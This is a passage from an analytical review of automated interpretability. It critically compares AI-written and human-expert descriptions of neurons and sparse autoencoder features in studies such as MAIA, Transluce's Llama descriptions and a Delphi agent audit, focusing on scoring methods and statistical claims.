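As in OpenAI's 2023 study, the machine writer and the judge were closely related. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, and GPT-4 wrote the test prompts and matched them to the descriptions. An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids any bias from this by using people as judges.

Crowd workers read one description and saw four sets of four ImageNet photographs. One set activated the neuron strongly and the other three were random. Ten people tried to pick the right set for each of the experts' 25 neurons per network, and guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time.

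| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

People did best with the experts' descriptions in all three networks. The published margins of error are 4 to 6 percentage points, so only the DINO gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. Those margins appear to treat the 250 answers per network as independent, although the ten answers about each neuron are correlated. Shaham and colleagues highlight MAIA's win over MILAN in this experiment but don't discuss its loss to the experts.

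The change of order on CLIP would be expected if GPT-4 favoured MAIA's wording, but it isn't proof, because the two tests also used different images and the gap on CLIP was small in both. The photographs could also have favoured the experts. They came from the same part of ImageNet as the exemplars, so a description that stuck closely to the exemplars would do well even if it generalised badly. But MAIA and the experts had access to the same exemplars, and this test is closer to the purpose of a description, which is to tell a person what to expect from a neuron.

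### How much the experiments helped

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a much simpler method, came close to MAIA on two of the networks. It runs no experiments and chooses labels from a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. In the generated-image test, its $A^+$ was 3.37 on ResNet and 3.36 on CLIP, just below MAIA's 3.50 and 3.41. Its $A^-$ was lower than MAIA's on both, so the difference between $A^+$ and $A^-$ was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect. It did badly on DINO, with an $A^+$ of only 0.44.

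Either experiments added little for many ResNet and CLIP neurons, or the test was too coarse to measure what they added. If a neuron responds to ties, the word "tie" is enough for GPT-4 to pick the right prompts. Specifying where the tie must be or who can wear it would hardly change the score.

The researchers also tested MAIA with restricted tools on the neurons that the experts described. With exemplars alone, MAIA's $A^+$ was 3.53 on ResNet, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP. With images from Stable Diffusion, it was 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. Generated images clearly raised the score on CLIP and DINO but barely changed it on ResNet.

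Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's score to 4.64 on ResNet and 4.34 on CLIP, above the experts' averages, but lowered it slightly on DINO. Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of its tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them. The improvement may also have come from testing hypotheses on the same kind of images used for scoring, since DALL-E 3 generated those too. The experts used MAIA's standard tools, so the higher scores don't show that MAIA would beat them if they also had DALL-E 3.

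The best evidence that experimenting helps comes from a task that included no comparison with humans. The team trained a small network to recognise four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually had its own background, such as snow or jungle. MAIA tested 50 of the network's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 neurons was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When GPT-4V only captioned each neuron's exemplars and the researchers kept the neurons with captions about dogs, accuracy was 69.0%.

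The same model did far better when it could run experiments, because exemplars that always show a dog in snow can't reveal whether the dog or the snow matters. The comparison is imperfect, since MAIA was asked directly about robustness in its prompt and the captions served a different purpose.

### Artificial neurons with a known answer

The researchers also built test cases with known answers, as Singh and colleagues had done for text. These were 85 artificial neurons, each of which used one existing model, Grounded DINO, to find objects that match a piece of text and another, SAM, to outline them. A neuron given the text "tail" highlighted tails in an image and returned Grounded DINO's confidence as its activation.

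Roughly half the artificial neurons detected one concept, such as stripes. Others detected either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. Still others detected one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA and the experts studied these neurons the same way as the real ones, except that the exemplars came from a different collection of images.

Ten crowd workers then compared each pair of descriptions with the true label and chose the better match. For the label "tail", the options might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

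| Comparison | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% to 27% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% to 17% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% to 47% |

Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as "slightly preferred" over the experts'. They give the 53% a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 percentage points, which can't be right, because an interval that narrow would take nearly a million votes. About 21 neurons with ten judges each give some 210 votes, for which the usual margin is about 7 points, so the result is a statistical tie.

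The experts did better against MILAN than MAIA did, with odds of winning a vote of 4.9 to 1 compared with MAIA's 2.7 to 1. If dividing one set of odds by the other predicted the direct comparison, MAIA would have won only about 36% of votes against the experts, but it won 53%. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, though, and MILAN may have done especially badly on those.

This is the cleanest test in the paper because people compare the descriptions with a known answer, so neither GPT-4 nor the image generator is involved in the judging. It is also an easy test, because the artificial neurons respond to things that people readily name. Their concepts came from MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions from which MILAN learned. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, crowd workers wrote these by summarising the highlighted regions of a neuron's top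 images in one sentence.

The researchers also had to leave out anything that Grounded DINO and SAM couldn't detect reliably. Their example is a neuron that responds to spokes radiating from a centre, as in bicycle wheels and flower petals. Expert judgement might matter most for neurons like that, but the artificial set contains none.

### MAIA's mistakes and its cost

MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then gave an overly specific description based on that picture without checking whether something more general would work as well. Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and also warn of conclusions drawn from small samples. MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis.

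The prompt may have contributed, because it instructs MAIA to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in earlier experiments. A single image with a new highest activation therefore has a lot of influence. The experts had the same instruction but could use their judgement about it. A second copy of GPT-4V described the images without knowing the hypotheses, which was meant to reduce the problem but evidently didn't remove it.

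Other mistakes came from the image tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, changed the wrong one or altered too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. If MAIA asks for a face without a tie and gets one with a tie, a high activation seems to count against the correct hypothesis that the neuron responds to ties. The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals, which helped but did not always work.

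Weaker models made more basic errors in MAIA's role. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. Both Gemini and the open model LLaVA-Next often copied the example experiments from the instructions instead of designing new ones.

MAIA is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) later included it in a crowd-sourced test, replacing GPT-4V with the cheaper and better GPT-4o. Describing 100 neurons still cost about $65 for one network, where roughly 10 neurons got no description on the first run, and about $116 for another, where roughly 20 got none. At those prices, describing a dictionary of a million features would cost between $650,000 and $1.2 million, compared with the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for descriptions without experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) therefore treats MAIA as impractical for a sparse autoencoder's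 thousands of features, but affordable once another method has narrowed them to a handful.

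## Llama neurons in 2024: Transluce's descriptions against one expert

In October 2024 Transluce, a new nonprofit research lab, released machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. On a sample of 100 neurons, these descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. This is the most prominent report of an AI system matching or beating a person at this task. The difference is too large to be due to chance in which neurons were sampled. But one person wrote all the human descriptions, the machine made about eight attempts for each of that person's, and the simulator that scored the descriptions was trained on machine-written ones.

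### How Transluce described 458,752 neurons

Choi and colleagues at Transluce wanted good descriptions without the expense of an agent like MAIA, which one of them, Sarah Schwettmann, had helped build. Their explainer reads exemplars and writes a description without running experiments, as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's study. Most of the improvement comes from writing many drafts and keeping the best.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies two quantities. If $z$ is the list of numbers arriving for a token, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two lists of learned weights, the activation is

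$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

where SiLU is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Since the second factor can be negative, a neuron can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. The team described the two directions separately, which made 917,504 descriptions in all. One neuron had its highest activations on texts about the east, such as beers from the American east coast, and its lowest on texts about the Pacific Northwest.

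The exemplars came from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages. The team split this text equally into a training set for writing descriptions, a validation set for choosing between drafts, and a test set for the final comparison.

The explainer received each exemplar as running text, with double curly brackets around the most active tokens. OpenAI's one-token-per-line format splits the sentence across lines, and it led to lower scores when the team tried both.

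GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, then wrote many drafts for each neuron. Each prompt had 10 to 20 randomly drawn exemplars and a different worked example. Giving the model more worked examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the drafts became more alike. The five drafts below, shortened here, describe a neuron in Llama's last layer.

| Draft | Score |
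|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| "specific delimited terms", mostly technical | 0.04 |
| terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The exemplars included a legal notice in capitals, an Italian sentence about dark matter and a Russian one about datasets. They share a pair of letters but no subject. The explainer still looked for a common subject in three of its drafts, and the one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the brackets the researchers added. With only one attempt, the explainer could easily have missed the pattern.

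### A simulator that learned from machine-written descriptions

The team fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator because scoring 25 drafts per description with a large general-purpose model would have been too slow.

Ideally, such a simulator would learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but the team lacked accurate descriptions, so they worked in two rounds. They first trained an initial simulator on randomly chosen drafts for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to rank the drafts for another 2,000 neurons and trained the final simulator on the top-ranked draft for each.

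The final simulator scored each draft on the 20 excerpts of validation text that activated the neuron most and on 5 random ones. The score is the same correlation OpenAI used.

The team also used the scores to improve the explainer, a step called distillation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each direction of 2,000 neurons, and the simulator scored them. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the highest-scoring description directly from the exemplars. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for each direction of every neuron in Llama, and the highest-scoring one went into the database.

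Generating more drafts raised the score of the best one, but with quickly diminishing returns. The best draft's average score followed a power law in the number of drafts so closely that a curve fitted on up to 25 drafts predicted the results for up to 50. The original GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 drafts to do as well as the fine-tuned version did with 50. A second distillation, into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raised scores a little further, but the database contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because the team could produce those faster.

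Writing the drafts cost about $16,000 and simulating them cost about $5,200. The total comes to $0.046 per neuron for both directions. MAIA cost 14 to 25 times as much per neuron in the later crowd-sourced test.

### The human expert

Four experts first described several randomly chosen neurons. One expert, an author of the study, consistently scored higher than the others and went on to describe 100 more neurons. The team sampled these at random from all layers and randomly picked the positive or negative direction for each. Describing them took six hours, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron.

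The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could also use the simulator. After writing a description, the expert could check its score on the validation text, revise it and check again. The expert could not see the explainer's descriptions. For both the expert and the explainer, the team kept the description with the highest validation score and scored it on the test text.

| | Machine | Human |
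|---|---|---|
| Writer | fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | one author, the top scorer of four experts |
| Evidence | 10 to 20 exemplars per draft | the same set of exemplars |
| Descriptions written per neuron | 25 | 3.01 on average |
| Could revise after seeing a score | no | yes |
| Final choice | best score on validation text | best score on validation text |

This human baseline was stronger than OpenAI's contractors or the labels that SASC beat, because the expert was the top scorer of four and could revise against the score. However, both choices favour someone who is good at writing for this simulator, which is not quite the same as being good at explaining neurons to people.

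The explainer had far more practice than the expert. It was trained on the top-scoring drafts among about 200,000 that the simulator had scored, while the expert scored about 300 in total. Unlike the experts in the MAIA study, the expert also could not test a hunch by trying a new input on the neuron. The expert spent less than four minutes on each neuron, so the task was to summarise exemplars rather than investigate the neuron.

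Outside annotators would have been better, because an author has a stake in the result, though nothing suggests that this one held back. The more serious limit is that testing a hundred neurons shows a good deal about how the pipeline compares with this person but almost nothing about how much experts differ. The other three experts apparently scored lower, so the pipeline would probably have beaten them by more.

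### The scores

Choi and colleagues recognised that their simulator might favour machine-written descriptions, since it had been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. They therefore used OpenAI's prompt to rescore all the descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they had not fine-tuned.

| Simulator | Machine | Human | Machine scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
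| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons | 0.000000004 |
| Untuned Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

The p-values come from a paired t-test, which compares the scores of the two descriptions of each neuron. The difference is unlikely to be due to luck in which neurons were chosen, and this is clearest with the fine-tuned simulator. A simple count supports this, since a fair coin flipped 100 times would give a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 only about 0.4% of the time.

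With the untuned simulator, the machine's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but the scores fell by about the same proportion, so its relative lead was 11% with one simulator and 12% with the other. The fine-tuned simulator's familiarity with machine-written descriptions therefore doesn't seem to account for much of the lead.

The second test doesn't remove every such advantage, though. The explainer had learned to write whatever scored well with the fine-tuned simulator, and some of that wording may suit any Llama model. The expert also revised descriptions to suit the fine-tuned simulator, but had much less practice. People didn't judge which description was better in either test.

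Human and machine descriptions tended to score well or badly on the same neurons. Choi and colleagues call this a good sign, because it suggests that the same neurons were difficult for both the simulator and the expert. They add that it can't guarantee that the simulator matches human preferences. The same pattern would also appear if some neurons can't be described briefly by anyone.

The scores are much higher than the 0.15 and 0.18 that OpenAI reported, but the two studies used different networks and different texts. When Transluce's researchers gave exemplars in OpenAI's format to GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions still scored above OpenAI's average. Some of the rise since 2023 must therefore have causes other than better writing. Similarly, the increase in the human score from 0.18 in 2023 to 0.55 in 2024 doesn't mean that people became three times better at writing descriptions.

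### Two descriptions of a reinforcement-learning neuron

The main example in Transluce's report is a neuron that activates on texts about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward. Its exemplars include a request for a Python function from that field, a list of settings for the Q-learning algorithm, and a passage about learning to steer a vehicle.

The automated description, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning (e.g., 'off-policy', 'learning', 'confidence rate')", scored 0.83. The expert's description, which scored 0.74, also included the phrase "terms related to reinforcement learning", and gave as examples efficiency, RL, policy, learning, converge, training and outcome measures.

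A reader would learn the same thing about what the neuron responds to from either description, but the examples differ. "Efficiency", "training" and "outcome measures" are common words outside reinforcement learning, so they may have led the simulator to predict activations where there were none. If so, the machine's description is a little more precise. Even so, the gap of 0.09 between these two nearly equivalent descriptions is larger than the average gap of 0.06 on which the whole comparison is based.

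Conversely, a simulator may be unable to use a correct description. Some of Llama's neurons activate on the hidden markers that separate the turns of a conversation. At first, the simulator couldn't fairly score descriptions that named these markers, whoever wrote them, because it treated them as actual markers in its own input. The team fixed this by adding new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary.

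### Twenty-five drafts against three

The machine chose from 25 drafts per neuron and the expert from about three. A simple model gives an idea of how much that could matter. Suppose that, for any given neuron, the scores of both writers' drafts vary independently around the same average $\mu$ with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and follow a normal distribution. The best of $n$ drafts then has an expected score of

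$$\mu + e_n\sigma, \qquad e_3 \approx 0.85, \quad e_{25} \approx 1.97$$

The machine's expected lead from the extra drafts alone is

$$(1.97 - 0.85)\,\sigma \approx 1.12\,\sigma$$

Dividing the actual lead of 0.06 by 1.12 gives $\sigma \approx 0.054$. If drafts for the same neuron typically differed by that much, the whole gap would appear even if the two writers were equally good.

A spread of 0.054 is not large. The five drafts for the "ab" neuron had a standard deviation of 0.35, although the team presumably picked that neuron because its drafts varied so much. If the typical spread were 0.1, the extra drafts should have given the machine a lead of 0.11. Its actual lead was only 0.06, which would mean the expert's average draft was better than the machine's.

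The number of wins points to the same conclusion. The machine wrote 25 of the 28 drafts for each neuron, so if all the drafts were equally good, it would have the best one 89% of the time. It had the best one for 75 of 100 neurons.

This is only an illustration, because its assumptions don't fit the study very well. The expert revised each draft knowing its score, so three drafts were probably worth more than three independent attempts. The expert could also stop early on an easy neuron and keep going on a hard one, and the average of 3.01 drafts doesn't show that variation.

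The draft that scores best on the validation text is not always the best on the test text, because its higher score is partly luck. In a separate check on 100 neurons, the machine's selected descriptions scored 0.04 lower on average on the test text than on the validation text. Extra drafts therefore help less than the formula implies, and the expected number of wins falls towards half.

The published comparison therefore can't show whether the expert or the machine would write better descriptions given the same number of drafts. Limiting the machine to three drafts per neuron on the same 100 neurons would have come closer to answering that, with no further work from the expert.

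Comparing 25 automated drafts with the expert's three is a fair test of two ways to label a network, because the practical advantage of automation is that it can produce many drafts at low cost. At the expert's pace, describing both directions of every neuron in Llama would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work. The pipeline did it for about $21,000. The comparison is weak evidence, though, that the pipeline interpreted individual neurons better than the expert did.

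### "Similar", "slightly better" and "consistently outperform"

Choi and colleagues described their result in three ways in the same report.

| Wording | How well the data support it |
|---|---|
| "similar quality to a human expert on automated metrics" | Well: the gap is small, and the wording names both the measure and the single expert |
| "score slightly better on our automated quality metrics" | Best: the machine led with both simulators |
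| "consistently outperform human descriptions" | Poorly: the human description scored higher on 25 neurons with one simulator and 35 with the other |

"Consistently" could mean that the machine's descriptions had the higher average with both simulators, which is true, but most readers will take it to mean that they scored higher nearly every time. Calculated from the p-values, the standard deviation of the machine's lead across neurons was roughly 0.09 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.17 with the untuned one, which is larger than the lead itself in both cases.

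The strongest wording also omits the measure and generalizes from one expert's descriptions to human descriptions. The researchers separately call the two sets "qualitatively similar". That seems fair for the examples printed in the report, but it is their impression, not a test result.

### What the scores leave out

One limitation Transluce acknowledges is that it generated the descriptions from, and mostly tested them on, the texts that activate a neuron most. The team sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

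Testing on strong activations also makes overly broad descriptions hard to catch, as Oikarinen and colleagues later showed for this kind of test set. Transluce's researchers encountered this problem when they used the descriptions in Monitor, an interface for tracing and changing what Llama does. They found that some neurons associated with the Bible in the database were active on examples with no biblical content. They concluded that such tools need descriptions precise enough for users to know when a neuron will stay inactive.

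Another limit is that, during fine-tuning, the simulator can learn links between wording and activations that no person would make. Suppose the explainer tended to write "specific technical terms" for neurons it could not interpret, and those neurons usually activated on fragments of words. The simulator could learn to predict activations on fragments whenever a description contained that phrase. The description would then score well but mislead a human reader. Choi and colleagues suggest training a simulator on the activations that people would predict from a description, which would discourage such links.

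The team describes the remaining limit as "the what, not the how". Descriptions cover which inputs activate a neuron, but not how earlier parts of the network cause this or how later parts use the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from the same Llama model in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron makes the token "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its Transluce description might be a reasonable account of when the neuron activates, but it doesn't mention John, so a reader would not learn from it what the two cases have in common.

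Two members of Transluce's 2024 team returned to the question of how neurons work together in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, written with Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). The paper estimates how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to a particular answer by multiplying the change in the neuron's activation between two inputs by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly when the researchers fixed the other neurons at their average values.

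That is good news for anyone who wants to describe neurons, because it means a manageable number of them can matter for a given behaviour. It doesn't show whether the descriptions of those neurons are correct, or whether a person would have written better ones.

### How the claim travelled

Transluce soon began to omit the qualifications. On the day of the release, its founders called the pipeline's output "state-of-the-art feature descriptions" in *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders*. In December 2024, co-founder Jacob Steinhardt gave a workshop talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the abstract, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, he promised descriptions "at or slightly above human quality", without mentioning automated metrics or a single expert.

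Also according to the abstract, the pipeline consists of open models with 8 billion parameters, but the descriptions compared with the expert's came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which is neither open nor known to be that size. Transluce's Llama explainer scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini in other tests, so it would probably have beaten the expert too, but the published comparison didn't include it.

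By January 2026, the emphasis had shifted from comparisons with people to comparisons with other models. In *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, Steinhardt wrote that the specialised explainer had outperformed "previous more expensive approaches that relied on general-purpose chatbots". He presented this as evidence that a small specialised model can beat a large general one, and named GPT-4 as the larger model. However, the 2024 report's direct comparisons were with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

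A reader of the post asked whether independent people had ever evaluated the descriptions, since a model with enough training might learn to write descriptions that another model would rate highly but a person would not. Someone, apparently a team member, replied that the score depends on real activations, not on a model's opinion, but conceded that an explainer could still gain by writing "simulator-friendly" descriptions and that this was "probably happening". As evidence of quality, they cited the comparison with human descriptions and manual spot checks, in which the higher-scoring descriptions "really did seem better".

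Spot checks by the people who built the system might well have exposed a simulator that gave high scores to nonsense descriptions. But they are unlikely to detect a bias of a few hundredths in favour of machine phrasing, and the reported lead was only 0.04 to 0.06.

Other researchers have mostly treated the work as a method and a source of data. In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list it among the studies that use simulator correlation, not among those with human evaluation. This is correct, since a person wrote the baseline but no person judged the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, thank Transluce for sharing its data. They criticize descriptions based on inputs for missing what a feature does to the model's output.

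*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used descriptions from Transluce's database to sort the neurons that are active when the model answers moral questions. GPT-4o-mini shortened the descriptions, a second program grouped similar ones, and GPT-4o-mini then gave each group a title. The study states that it did not verify individual descriptions on its moral prompts or test the group titles against any neuron's activations. A mistake in an original description could therefore carry over into the shortened version and the group title.

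More recent projects rely less on a single description. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons for safety work using automated descriptions, exemplars and an estimate of which words each neuron makes more likely. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have AI agents run experiments before describing neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given these descriptions, a judge model can distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It can also write texts that activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results test the descriptions against the neurons' behavior, so they don't show how well a human writer would have done.

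Nobody appears to have repeated Transluce's comparison using other annotators. No title on Transluce's *Research* page, which runs to November 2026, suggests that the lab has done so. The page now lists the original report with "Explanation" in place of "Description" in its title.

Repeating the comparison would not be hard. Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation* provides the code, a notebook for describing a single neuron and 427 gigabytes of ready-made exemplars, though the code for fine-tuning the simulator had not yet been released. Each new annotator would need about six hours. The closest later comparison with human experts, in Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, used a different pipeline.

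## Sparse autoencoder features: researchers who investigated more and scored lower

Transluce's expert spent less than four minutes on each neuron and couldn't test new inputs. In a project from late 2025, interpretability researchers describing features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could test their own prompts and change the network's internal state before writing, but their descriptions scored far lower than those of two automated methods. EleutherAI's July 2024 comparison on SAE features had found little difference between descriptions by a person and by several models. Much of the gap in the 2025 project seems to come from the scoring model's difficulty in using what the researchers wrote.

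### One author and 35 features of GPT-2

EleutherAI ran its comparison while developing detection and fuzzing. Gonçalo Paulo, one of the authors, described 35 features of a GPT-2 SAE by hand, and language models of several sizes described 350 features. Llama 3 70B scored the descriptions.

For detection, the team drew five activating texts from each tenth of a feature's activation distribution and added 20 texts that did not activate it. For fuzzing, they drew seven texts from each tenth, marking the right tokens in five and the wrong ones in two. Weak activations therefore counted as much as strong ones. Transluce's test was narrower because most of its texts were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly.

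The team listed as a key finding that the models' explanations were "similar to explanations found by humans". The human average had wide error bars because there were only 35 hand-written descriptions. If, for illustration, scores vary between features by about 10 percentage points, an average over 35 features is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The finding is good evidence against a large gap, but the models or the humans could have been slightly better.

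Paulo was also an unusual human baseline, having helped design the test and so knowing what kind of description scores well on it. The team cautioned that people do not always write for these scores, but this applies less to Paulo than to most human writers.

The same experiments gave an early sign that more evidence does not always raise scores. The team gave the explainer some of the statistics a person would look at when studying a feature on Neuronpedia, including activation strengths and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. They also had it reason step by step. None of this improved scores significantly. The models tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions. The team thought this might be due to the models' size or to the use of compressed versions.

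### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne did their project in the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. They began by looking for faults in Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for describing and scoring features. Delphi's explainer reads a set of texts that activate a feature and writes one description, without running experiments.

They took the first 50 features of a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each feature had one description from Delphi and one from a person. They judged Delphi's descriptions against five criteria. A description had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two brief sentences, hold up on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. A description failed if it missed any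 one of these, and 19 of the 50 failed.

| Fault | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens, but no mention of a paragraph-break pattern |
| Effect on output missed | 7 | Feature 11: patterns in the input, though the feature anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", where the real pattern is tokens ending in "u" |
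| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words about days and time ranges, for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

Parkhamchuk and Payne say that Delphi's explanations "fail 38% of the time". That figure comes from a sample of 50, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 52%. It also depends on a demanding definition of failure. Of the 19 descriptions that failed, nine (18% of the sample) would mislead a reader about when the feature activates. Three others were correct but hard to read. The rest failed the criterion about output, which Delphi could hardly have met because it doesn't look at which tokens a feature promotes.

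The audit also had no outside judges. The people who set the criteria applied them, knowing that the descriptions were Delphi's. They did not report auditing the human descriptions in the same way, although they assume those descriptions were good when they argue that the humans lost unfairly.

### An agent with a researcher's tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these faults. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and its tools let it do what a researcher can do on Neuronpedia. It could look at texts from any part of the activation range, similar texts that did not activate the feature, and the tokens the feature promotes. It could also score a draft and revise it.

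The most useful tool tested hypotheses in four ways:

- The agent wrote texts that should activate the feature.
- It wrote texts that should not. For one feature, it tried sentences about music videos and found that the pattern was recorded evidence, not the word "video".
- It wrote matched pairs that differed only in the element it suspected.
- It wrote edge cases designed to prove its current hypothesis wrong.

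Another tool was for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation as the model generates text to see how the text changes. Too much steering produced gibberish, so the tool searched for a suitable strength by measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

The agent sometimes did clearly better than Delphi in targeted runs on features where Delphi had failed. Delphi had described feature 6 as responding to the preposition "on". The agent found that it responds to nouns related to television, which often follow that word. For feature 20, the agent dropped the token lists and identified the paragraph breaks. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's descriptions generally shorter and more readable than Delphi's.

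The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, describing every feature of this small SAE would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000. By comparison, Transluce spent about $21,000 on more than 900,000 descriptions.

### The scores on 27 features

The agent did not beat Delphi's scores, and Parkhamchuk and Payne wondered whether any method could. So they asked expert interpretability researchers to describe features using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. The researchers wrote their descriptions to meet the five criteria. All three methods had scores for 27 features.

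| | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding score | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary gives 58% for the researchers, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the researchers' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages of detection and the two other scores. The researchers trailed the agent by 14.0 points and Delphi by 16.2 on the averages, and by 22.9 and 27.1 on detection alone.

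Both gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the three methods had been equally good, the probability of the researchers winning at most one of the 27 features would have been about 1 in 4,000. The number of drafts might explain the result in Transluce's study, but it cannot here, because Delphi generated only one description per feature and still had the highest average.

Delphi may have had a smaller advantage from the overlap that Chen found between the library's test texts and the ones it shows the explainer. If 10 of the 50 activating test texts overlapped here too, and Delphi's descriptions were right about all 10 while the researchers' were wrong about all 10, the overlap would account for 10 points on detection. Even this extremely unlikely case would leave 17 points unexplained.

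Most of the difference disappears on the embedding score, where the researchers were only 1.6 points behind. This score uses an embedding model to measure whether activating texts are closer in meaning to the description than other texts are, without using a language model to judge whether the description applies.

So their descriptions named roughly the right subject matter. The embedding score can't show much more than that, because a description with the right words could score well even if it got conditions such as "only at the start of a sentence" wrong.

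### Three descriptions that scored badly

Delphi's explanation of feature 1 was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human description scored 59%. It was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Parkhamchuk and Payne's general explanation is that qualifications confuse the scoring model. For this feature, the numbers allow a stronger conclusion. Every text that contains "so far" fits both descriptions. A careful reader of the human one would therefore accept all the texts that contain Delphi's phrase, and could do worse only by also accepting texts with "thus far" or "to date" that don't activate the feature. If such a reader accepted every activating text and still scored 59%, then

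$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1 - q)\right) = 0.59, \qquad q = 0.82$$

where $q$ is the share of non-activating texts that the reader wrongly accepted. Nothing like 82% of ordinary texts contain "thus far" or "to date". So even if the researcher was wrong about both phrases, the description should have scored close to Delphi's. Either the scoring model misapplied it or something went wrong in the scoring run.

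The model may have treated the single words as the trigger. Almost every English text of any length contains "to", so a model checking for "so", "thus" or "to" would accept nearly everything and score a little over 50%. A list of the model's answers would show whether this guess is right.

Feature 7, which the researcher described as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, is harder to judge. The description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, but Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate when they tested it by hand. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the description led the model towards the wrong texts.

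Nearly every text contains grammatical words, so a yes-or-no answer about a whole text depends on what counts as "nonstandard". The model may have picked out texts that looked odd in general, such as computer code or badly formatted web pages, while the feature activated on ordinary prose with one unusual "of". A similar feature description, "function words in narrative text", scored 39% on detection, while "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95%. Month names are rare enough that the model could almost ignore the "temporal contexts" condition.

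But the description of feature 7 could also have been wrong. Testing by hand usually means writing sentences that fit the description and checking that the feature activates. This shows little about which texts in a large collection activate it for other reasons. The agent also did poorly on this feature. It proposed several unrelated meanings and tested four theories over five rounds, but its final description had an embedding score of 73.1%, well below the agent's average.

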